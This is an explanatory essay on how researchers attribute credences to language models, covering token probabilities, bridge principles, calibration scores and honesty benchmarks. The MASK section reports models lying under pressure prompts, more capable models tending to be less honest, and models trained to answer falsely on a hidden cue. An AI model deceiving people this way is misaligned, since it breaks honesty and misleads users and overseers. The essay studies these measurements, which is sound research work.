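# Credence attribution to large language models: how researchers measure a model's confidence in a proposition

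## What a credence is and why researchers attribute credences to language models

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, conventionally measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "the director of *Fight Club* was Fincher" do. Theories of human choice have long used credences to help explain why a person takes an umbrella or turns down a bet. Researchers who evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now attribute credences to these models too, reporting, for instance, that a model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes such attributions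 as commonplace and their theoretical basis as unclear.

Credence comes in degrees, unlike the everyday, all-or-nothing kind of belief that philosophers call full belief. Two people may both believe that the last train has not left, one with a credence of 0.8 and the other with 0.99, and perhaps only the second will walk to the station without checking. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which examines whether language models can have knowledge, starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief but treats belief as a quantity that should rise and fall with the evidence.

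A credence is also different from a belief about chances. Someone who thinks a coin is fair believes that its chance of landing heads is one half, and may be very sure of it. Once the coin has landed but is still covered, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, yet the person's credence in heads is still 0.5. Similarly, if a chatbot outputs "there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow", that is a claim about the weather, and one can still ask how confident the model is in it.

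### From tokens to propositions

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, or weights, are set by training on text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be". To generate text, software picks one token at random, using these probabilities as the odds, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, a model might yield "David" on the first draw and "Fincher" on the second. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked.

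Whoever runs the model can also tilt the lottery. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here *x* is a token's logit and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. The first token gets 73% of the probability at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2, even though the model's weights are the same in each case. Each layer of the network also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input. Some researchers look for confidence in the activations instead of in the output.

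Pretraining adjusts a model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, typically using example conversations and people's rankings of its answers. Post-training strongly affects how a chatbot talks about its own certainty. It is also one reason Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is inferring that a system trained to predict the next token can do nothing but predict tokens. The inference fails because a system's training objective need not fully describe what the system does.

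Measuring a language model's credences is difficult because its output probabilities apply to tokens, whereas credences apply to propositions. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) give the example of a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work, and who is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine". If a model were certain of a claim but had ten equally natural ways to phrase it, each phrasing might have a probability of about 0.1, and a researcher who looked at only one would wrongly conclude that the model doubted the claim. Adding the ten probabilities would fix this, but Lin and colleagues note that a complex claim has a vast range of paraphrases that is hard to demarcate. Researchers therefore need a way to infer a credence from numbers about tokens, and the network's design does not determine which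 method they should use.

### Reasons for measuring confidence

One reason to attribute credences to language models is that test scores do not show how certain a model is of its answers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, compare models to students in a multiple-choice exam, two of whom may choose the same answer with different degrees of certainty. They gave a range of open models questions with six options each and measured uncertainty by conformal prediction. This method uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the correct option should pass at least 90% of the time, and then keeps every option that passes it on each new question. A model counts as more uncertain if more options are kept on average. On reading comprehension, Llama-2-7B answered 65.79% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-7B 65.39%, but the method kept an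 average of 2.39 options for Llama-2-7B and 2.77 for DeepSeek-7B. A more accurate model can also be more uncertain. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B scored 91.0% and Yi-6B 76.5%, but the method kept slightly more options for Qwen-14B, 2.02 against 1.88.

Credences also have a practical use. Lin and colleagues argue that when a model conveys well-founded uncertainty, people can tell how far to trust each statement, which matters especially where nobody can look up the answer, as with economic forecasts or open problems in science. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a model that withholds every answer that might be wrong can also withhold many correct ones. In a simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and confidence scores of realistic quality, reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.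 If the model could instead mark doubtful answers with an honest "I think, but I am not sure", users would keep the information and know to check it. Yona and colleagues add that a model with access to a search engine needs the same signal to determine when to search and how to interpret the results.

A third reason to attribute credences to models is to test their honesty, and this reason depends more heavily on belief than the first two. On the standard definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will accept it. To detect lies, a tester needs to know what the model believes, because comparing its statements with the facts cannot distinguish a lie from an error the model learned in training.

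### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of 1,500 examples on this distinction. Each example centres on a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each one, people wrote a pressure prompt that gives the model an incentive to assert something false, often by asking for text that could mislead an audience, such as a press statement. The researchers run this prompt and then, separately, ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. Another language model records the position, if any, that each answer takes on the proposition.

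If the model's neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues take them as its belief. If its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. They record evasive answers separately, and they treat a model whose neutral answers conflict as having "no belief" on the matter, so it cannot lie about it. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the truth, so a model can be honest about a false belief or lie despite having a true one.

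They tested 30 models. Of the ten in their main table, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. None of the leading models they charted gave an openly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), a pattern that a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

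Scores have since changed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one model, reports that this model and several others answered honestly about 45% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did so 88.3% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adding an "honesty" direction to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B raised its share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%. It is unclear how far such scores carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a social deception game and found no statistically significant relation, though with so few models it could have detected only a strong one.

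There is some evidence that the test detects lies. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to take the pressure off, and its admissions of lying matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But a model that can compare its earlier answer with the facts may well admit a falsehood whether or not it had anything like a belief when it answered. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises two further doubts. A model that is given a persona and a motive may be playing a part, with no intent to mislead anyone. A prompt can also apparently change what the model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its neutral answer might be sincere. Ren and colleagues had foreseen both problems and excluded obvious fiction and prompts that present supposed new evidence. Whether that is enough depends on what a model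 believes while answering a pressure prompt, and the neutral questions don't measure this directly because they are asked in a different context.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses the problem of personas by stipulating that a model's "default belief" is what the ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. It counts contradictions of that belief under role-play as lies. However, the study keeps only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so belief and truth coincide throughout its data, and a detector that tracked truth would score as well as one that tracked belief.

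MASK tests only for full belief, not degrees of belief. If each of the five neutral answers independently had an 80% chance of coming out the same way, all five would agree on that answer about a third of the time, and the model would then appear to believe it firmly. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used 334 MASK items and two other collections to ask models for two ratings: how likely their answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When told to give a credible falsehood on the MASK items, the model Qwen3-32B rated its deceptive answers at 0.08 for truth and 0.44 for defensibility. When the instructions also demanded the highest confidence it could justify, the defensibility rating rose to 0.70 and the truth rating fell to 0.06. A single question about "confidence" could have measured either quantity.

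The model's truth ratings stayed fairly low when the researchers showed it its answer again without the instruction to deceive. But two models that earlier researchers had trained to answer falsely when given a hidden cue rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 on average. That training may have changed what these models believe, or only what they report. Asad and colleagues accept that their findings concern reports, not verified internal beliefs.

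### Do researchers mean it literally?

Ren and colleagues similarly grant that people still dispute whether models truly believe things in the human sense, and say that they "operationalize" belief as consistency of response. Keeling and Street, however, think that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, rather than as a manner of speaking. On this reading, the scientists are describing mental states of the same kind as human credences, and what they say is true or false depending on whether the models have those states. This is a claim only about what the attributions mean, so they could all be false if models turn out to have no credences.

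Keeling and Street start by presuming that the attributions are descriptions. They look like descriptions, and scientists back them with measurements, which would be odd if the scientists thought there was no fact to measure. Keeling and Street then try to eliminate the two most obvious alternatives. One is that "the model is 75% confident" is shorthand for a token probability. They say this would be plausible if researchers only attributed confidence in propositions about which token follows which, but researchers also attribute confidence in propositions about film directors and many other subjects.

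That reply seems too quick, because shorthand for a fact about tokens could still have a film director as its topic. A homeowner who says that the thermostat thinks it is cold is talking loosely about the state of a switch, even though the supposed thought is about the room. A better reply is that researchers also infer a model's confidence from what it reports and from how often it repeats an answer, and they treat the results of these different techniques as bearing on one another. For example, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) checks models' reported confidence against figures computed from logits, which it calls internal confidence, and treats the gap between them as a shortcoming of the reports. If each figure were shorthand for the procedure that produced it, a difference between them would be no more of a problem than a difference between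 someone's height and weight.

The other alternative, that researchers are only eliciting useful probabilities, is harder to dismiss. An engineer who wants to warn users about doubtful answers needs calibrated numbers, meaning that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct. Any signal with this property will do, whether or not it reflects a credence. Keeling and Street object that the researchers say they want honesty, including about the model's own internal state. They quote Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who would eventually like systems that "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence", and they cite a remark by Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual. Anyone who worries about such imitation must think the model has an internal state that the imitation could misrepresent.

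### A calibrated number and the model's own confidence

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, without expressing the model's own confidence. Suppose a model has learned to reproduce the confidence levels of a well-calibrated doctor. Its 70% claims come true 70% of the time because the doctor's did, but the figures might have nothing to do with how sure the model is. Yona and colleagues give a starker case, in which a model is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use the figure to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Conversely, an overconfident person who sincerely says "95%" and is right half the time expresses their credence accurately, even though the credence is poorly calibrated. Honesty depends on whether stated confidence matches the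 speaker's actual confidence, and Yona and colleagues call this match faithful uncertainty.

Lin and colleagues addressed their own worry by training GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Its strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic differ greatly from people's, so copying human expressions of doubt would not have made it calibrated. They thought a model that stayed calibrated across diverse questions was unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. This counts against the idea that the model imitates people, but less against the idea that it follows a rule of thumb about kinds of question, such as the one Yona and colleagues imagine, "always hedge when the prompt contains rare entities". Lin and colleagues ruled out certain simple rules, such as one based on the size of the numbers in a sum, but no one can rule out every such rule.

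The stated interest in honesty shows that these researchers have the concept of a model's own confidence and want to measure it, but not that every figure they publish is an attempt to state it. Kadavath and colleagues describe only what they would *eventually* like. Lin and colleagues put "beliefs" in quotation marks and define an honest model as one that can communicate whatever it represents internally, which need not include credences. Their training targets also reflect GPT-3's track record. For each type of arithmetic question, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that rate as the correct confidence for every question of that type. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might therefore receive a low figure, since GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications. Such a target does not settle whether the trained model's figures also express its confidence in the particular answer.

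The same goes for Ye and colleagues, who compare models to students taking an exam. Keeling and Street quote this comparison as a sign that models are supposed to have the same kind of state as people. But Ye and colleagues use conformal prediction, which uses an answer key to set its cut-off. They count this as an advantage over entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, because entropy takes no account of accuracy. It is an advantage for judging reliability, but a student's confidence does not depend on the answer key, so a measure of that confidence should not depend on it either. Keeling and Street claim only that attributions are literal "in general" and allow for exceptions. The exceptions seem to include some of their own examples, at least when it comes to the figures rather than the prose around them.

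Keeling and Street's elimination does not rule out another reading. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden quantity, inferred from its answers to some prompts, that is worth positing if it predicts the model's responses to others. They set aside whether this is what belief fundamentally is. Keeling and Street had rejected a related view, on which credences are formal constructs derived from an agent's choices, partly because researchers were not citing consistent choices as evidence. Smolin and Wilder do cite them, using prompts that include practical decisions and bets as well as requests for a probability. They also treat a model's stated probability as a measurement of the hidden quantity that is noisy and can be better or worse. Their approach thus distinguishes eliciting a number from measuring a credence without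 assuming that models have humanlike mental states.

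## The Geng et al. survey: families of technique and how they are scored

For an overview of how researchers measure a model's confidence, Keeling and Street cite *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. The survey sorts other researchers' techniques, introduces none of its own, and lists its lack of original experiments among its limitations. A confidence figure credited to the survey would therefore mean little unless the reader knew which technique had produced it.

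### Sorting techniques by access

Geng and colleagues sort techniques mainly by how much access to the model they require. White-box methods need access to the model's internals as it runs, whereas black-box methods need only its text output. The difference mattered in 2023 because the companies behind the strongest models, including GPT-4, did not let customers see output probabilities.

The simplest white-box techniques use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. At 0.9 per token, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35, so researchers usually adjust for length. Other techniques use the model's activations, often by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as whether a statement is true. Researchers can also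 use meaning, by grouping answers with the same meaning, such as "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher", and adding up their probabilities. Geng and colleagues note that meaning mostly supplements token probabilities and activations.

A researcher who can see only a model's text output can ask the model how sure it is (reported confidence) or ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree (a consistency-based estimate). Failing that, the researcher can use the probabilities from a different model, called a surrogate, whose inner workings can be inspected.

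Many techniques are hybrids, so Geng and colleagues draw the families as overlapping circles. One black-box hybrid samples several answers, each with a confidence reported by the model, and combines those confidences with how much the answers agree. P(True), a white-box method, has the model judge its own answer true or false and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Geng and colleagues place P(True) where all three white-box circles overlap, because internal states and meaning influence that probability. By that reasoning, nearly every output probability would belong there, since a model computes all of them from its activations. The circles show what a researcher needs to use a technique better than they show what the resulting number measures.

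Keeling and Street regroup the techniques by kind of evidence into three families: reported confidence, consistency-based estimates and output probabilities. They mention a fourth family, methods that look for a representation of truth in the activations, in a footnote, and discuss it only when they ask whether models have credences at all. They omit surrogate models without explanation. The regrouping also changes what is scored. P(True) applies to an answer the model has just given, whereas Keeling and Street, in their example, give the model a proposition, "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", and read off the probability of "True".

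More recent surveys classify the methods differently. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into verbalizing, latent-information, consistency-based and semantic-clustering methods. The latent-information class combines token probabilities and activations, while meaning, previously treated as a supplement, has a class of its own. Classifying methods by their access to the model probably became less useful once some techniques had versions that needed different levels of access. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. It originally required token probabilities, but a later version counts the answers with each meaning instead. The survey has no class for surrogates, and it excludes most trained probes because it leaves out methods that need additional data.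 *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, makes the study of models' internal mechanisms one of its four classes, much like Keeling and Street's fourth family.

Xia and colleagues also ran experiments comparing techniques from all four classes on one Llama model and five sets of questions. They excluded methods for improving calibration and scored each technique only on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, whereas Geng and colleagues had given calibration equal prominence.

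### Ranking answers and matching frequencies

Geng and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute confidence. Relative confidence is about order. If *c* is the confidence figure for an answer, then for any two answers *i* and *j* the figures should satisfy

$$c_i \le c_j \iff P(\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}) \le P(\text{answer } j \text{ is correct})$$

Absolute confidence is about the numbers themselves, and is the same thing as calibration. For every confidence level *q*,

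$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = q) = q$$

Relative confidence concerns discrimination, which is how well a confidence figure separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale.

Researchers usually score discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of correct answers whose confidence passes a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the cut-off is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random figures score 0.5. Only the order matters, so halving every figure would leave the AUROC unchanged.

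For calibration the usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. One sorts the *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

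Geng and colleagues warn that the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.6 and another 50 a confidence of 0.8, and is right 70% of the time in both groups. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.1. With one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0.

The Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950, covers both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It also splits into three parts, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes compactly. With *F* for the stated probability and *Y* for the outcome,

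$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(F - E[Y|F])^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y|F])}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for miscalibration. It measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution is a reward for discrimination, which means sorting events into groups with different frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and equals the score of someone who always states the base rate (the overall frequency of the event).

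Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. Cara picks out the same 40 days but forecasts 90% on those and 40% on the rest.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (always 30%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
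| Ben (60% or 10%) | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cara (90% or 40%) | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Ann's calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Cara knows as much as Ben about which days will be wet, yet her Brier score is worse than Ann's because her probabilities are too extreme. Yona and colleagues' example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer uses the same trick as Ann, repeating one probability. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, give this trick as their reason for focusing on measures of ranking.

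Improving calibration can also unintentionally worsen discrimination. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a form of histogram binning, which replaces all the probabilities in a given range with the observed frequency for that range. Earlier researchers had recommended it based on a measure of calibration error. Across seven image classifiers sorting pictures into ten categories, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score (in hundredths) from 0.063 to 0.009, but worsened the total score from 0.781 to 1.832 and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. A smoother correction improved calibration and kept discrimination intact.

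Brier scores need care when comparing models, because the uncertainty part depends on how often each model is right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence gets a score of 0.05, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence gets 0.24, even though both follow Ann's method. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench* to rate the reported confidence of 15 leading models. They found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that several did worse than a baseline they call calibrated-random. They present the score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects accuracy and discrimination.

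They chose the Brier score partly because it is a proper scoring rule, one that rewards forecasters for stating their real estimate. If Ben's credence in rain is *p* and he states *q*, he should expect a penalty of

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. This looks like a way to get at credences, but the incentive works only on a forecaster who is trying to score well. Grading a model's figures after it has produced them gives it no reason to be sincere. Training a model to minimise the score might, although training could also change the credences that one set out to measure.

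### Confidence in an answer and credence in a proposition

All of these scores compare confidence figures with the facts, which suits Geng and colleagues because they treat confidence as the chance that the model's own answer is correct. A credence, by contrast, attaches to a proposition, whether or not the model has given that proposition as an answer.

The difference hardly matters for yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "no" when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and is 80% confident in that answer, we can infer that its credence that he did is 0.2, provided its credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. But if the question is who directed the film, and the model answers "Fincher" with a confidence of 0.4, we can't tell from that figure how the remaining 0.6 is divided between Quentin Tarantino, Sofia Coppola and everybody else.

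Longer answers widen the gap. A short biography might contain ten claims, each deserving a credence of 0.95. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is correct is about 0.6, which is not the model's credence in any of the ten claims. Some techniques in the survey don't involve an answer at all. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", uses a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the model can answer a question. A high value for the *Fight Club* question would suggest that the model can name the film's director, but wouldn't indicate which name it would give.

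The definition has changed little since. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines confidence as the estimated probability that an answer to a question is correct, though it assigns a figure to any pair of question and answer. That comes closer to a credence, because a researcher could in principle ask about Tarantino as well as Fincher. But the definition leaves open who makes the estimate, which could be a person or program that knows nothing about the model's internal state.

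### Predicting accuracy from outside the model

Someone who kept a record of Cara's forecasts could rescale them to match Ben's by reading her "90%" as 60% and her "40%" as 10%. This would help her listeners, but nobody would conclude that Cara had been only 60% sure when she said "90%". The rescaled figure combines what she said with how often the event happens when she says it.

Researchers do the same to neural networks with temperature scaling, which corrects a network's probabilities by changing a single number, the temperature. They choose the temperature that makes the correct answers to a set of held-out examples as probable as possible, and accuracy stays the same because the top-ranked option doesn't change (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this the simplest and fastest of the corrections it tested,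 and often the most effective. The corrected probability may well be a better guide to accuracy than the model's own confidence, but it can't be computed without an answer key. The same is true of the conformal prediction of Ye and colleagues.

Geng and colleagues also describe a correction that needs no answer key, called contextual calibration. It feeds the model a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of a real question. If the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, it evidently has a bias toward "yes", and the method divides that bias out. A real question that also yields 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" then comes out at 0.5 each. This might bring the number closer to the model's credence, because it removes an influence unrelated to the question. Whether rescaling moves a figure further from a credence therefore depends on what the correction is fitted to.

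Surrogate models raise the same difficulty more sharply, since the number comes from a model other than the target. Shrivastava and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they gave Llama 2 the same multiple-choice questions and used its probability for its own chosen answer as the confidence figure for GPT-4's answer. They scored these figures by averaging GPT-4's accuracy over growing shares of the questions, starting with those that had the highest confidence. Random figures would score 73.5%, which is GPT-4's accuracy on all the questions. GPT-4's reported confidence scored 80.5%, and Llama 2's probabilities scored 82.1%. For GPT-3.5, the surrogate raised the AUROC from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.71.

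Shrivastava and colleagues think the surrogate worked, even though Llama 2 was much weaker than GPT-4, because models tend to find the same questions hard. They found that a surrogate worked better the more its correct answers overlapped with the target's. GPT-4's reports were also very coarse, with a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions. Adding just a thousandth of Llama 2's probability to GPT-4's reports, enough to do little more than break ties, raised the score to 83.0%, better than either source alone.

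They conclude that surrogates can effectively estimate the "internal confidences" of stronger models. But they had no access to GPT-4's internal confidence and scored the surrogates' figures against its accuracy, so their results support only the weaker claim that surrogates can help predict whether GPT-4 is correct. Geng and colleagues also caution that the method assumes a similarity between models that needs further testing.

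A more basic problem is that the method can attach Llama 2's confidence in one answer to a different answer from GPT-4. If GPT-4 chooses option B and Llama 2 chooses C with a probability of 0.9, the method assigns 0.9 to GPT-4's answer, even though Llama 2 itself gives B at most 0.1. The figure would be the same whichever option GPT-4 had chosen. It therefore has no *within-question discrimination*, a term that Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, use for the ability to separate right from wrong answers to a single question. A credence has to be able to differ between "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Tarantino directed *Fight Club*". Using Llama 2's probability for B would fix this, but it would at best measure Llama 2's confidence in B, not GPT-4's.

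In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can judge its own answers better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of the two would get right. When they saw only the questions, the two did about equally well at predicting either model's success. When they also saw the answers, Qwen judged both models more accurately, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to its greater knowledge of the subject matter. They then trained a much smaller model on the past successes and failures of eight models. It predicted the correctness of answers from Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight, with a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for a score derived from Qwen3-32B's own output probabilities.

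Xiao and colleagues infer that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. Models could still have credences, since a person whose confidence depended entirely on how hard a question looked would be just as easy to predict from outside. But the result shows that a figure can predict a model's accuracy without being the model's own confidence. The small model had no access to Qwen3-32B's internal state, yet its figures were better calibrated than those taken from Qwen3-32B itself.

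## Credence from output probabilities

A model's own output probabilities at least come from the model whose credence is being measured, unlike figures from a surrogate. To get a credence from them, a researcher asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and runs the network once without generating an answer. The network returns a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher selects the tokens that count as answers and converts their probabilities into a single number. The method involves no random sampling, so the same question in the same words gives the same number each time.

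The conversion is the hard part. Suppose a model returns these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.05 |
| No | 0.15 |
| no | 0.05 |
| probably | 0.06 |
| all others | 0.04 |

A bridge principle is a rule that turns such a list into a credence in the proposition that Fincher directed the film. Keeling and Street examine three of these rules and reject them all.

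### Three bridge principles

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes". If *X* is the proposition and *s* is a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny it, then

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s)$$

In the example this is 0.55. Keeling and Street object that "yes" and "Sure" affirm the proposition just as well. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) calls this problem surface form competition, in which several spellings of one answer split its probability.

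The additive principle sums the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s)$$

This gives 0.70. Researchers often use such sums. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), for instance, adds up variants of "True" and "False", including uppercase forms and forms with a leading space. Keeling and Street object that affirmations and denials do not use up all the probability. In the example they total 0.90, and some of the rest goes to unrelated tokens, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". A model that was certain of *X* but had a one-in-ten chance of changing the subject could not get a credence above 0.90.

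The normalised principle therefore divides by the total for both kinds of answer:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s)}$$

The credence is now 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. Keeling and Street reject this principle too, because it leaves out answers such as "probably".

Dividing also hides how likely the model is to answer at all. If affirmations had a probability of 0.007 and denials 0.002, with nearly all the remaining probability on the opening words of a refusal, the credence would still be 0.78. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) took a precaution against this in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, when they measured confidence in multiple-choice answers. They tried four prompts and chose the one that put the most probability on the answer labels, which they took as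 a sign that the model had understood the task.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sums to measure how decisive a model is, regardless of which verdict it favors. Its certainty score is the absolute difference between the total probability of the "true" tokens and that of the "false" tokens, which in the example is 0.70 − 0.20, or 0.50. But if the two most probable tokens give the same verdict, the method sets the score to 1. This exception reintroduces surface form competition. If the 0.20 for denial were split among "No", "no" and "NO" as 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, the top two tokens would be "Yes" and "yes", and the score would rise from 0.50 to 1 although neither total had changed.

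### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, arrived at almost the same formula as the normalised principle, but they defend it. They call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. It asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, *as*(*p*), and all the ways of dissenting, *ds*(*p*). The credence is

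$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Unlike the normalised principle as Keeling and Street state it, these sums include answers of several tokens, such as "I couldn't agree more". The first token alone can mislead, since an answer that begins with "No" might continue "No doubt about it". But including longer answers makes the sums harder to compute. Keeling and Street point out that there are infinitely many ways to affirm a proposition if answers can be any length. The sums must also avoid double counting, since the probability of "Yes" already includes that of "Yes, indeed".

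Hofweber and colleagues suggest that using only "yes" and "no" may be enough for practical purposes, and they leave it to experiment to show how close the result comes to the full ratio for a given model. In the example, the capitalised pair gives 0.55/0.70, or 0.79, which is very close to the full ratio. The lowercase pair gives 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. Hofweber and colleagues considered forcing the model to choose between the two words, but preferred a method that leaves the model and the prompt unchanged. Adding an instruction to the prompt could change the probabilities, but blocking every other token and rescaling the remaining two probabilities gives exactly the same ratio as the original probabilities.

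The two teams also differ on what the formula is for. Keeling and Street treat a credence as a mental state that, if it exists, is independent of any formula, and they ask whether output probabilities are good evidence of it. Hofweber and colleagues use the formula to define credence for models that have beliefs. They also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence, which provides some outside check on the definition. A ratio taken from one prompt cannot show that a model's beliefs behave this way.

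### Answers such as "probably"

Keeling and Street object that the normalised principle has no consistent reason to exclude "probably". It excludes "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but "probably", "unlikely" and "perhaps" do express one. Keeling and Street also do not see how the principle could include these words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, the principle would have to combine how probable each word is with how much confidence it conveys.

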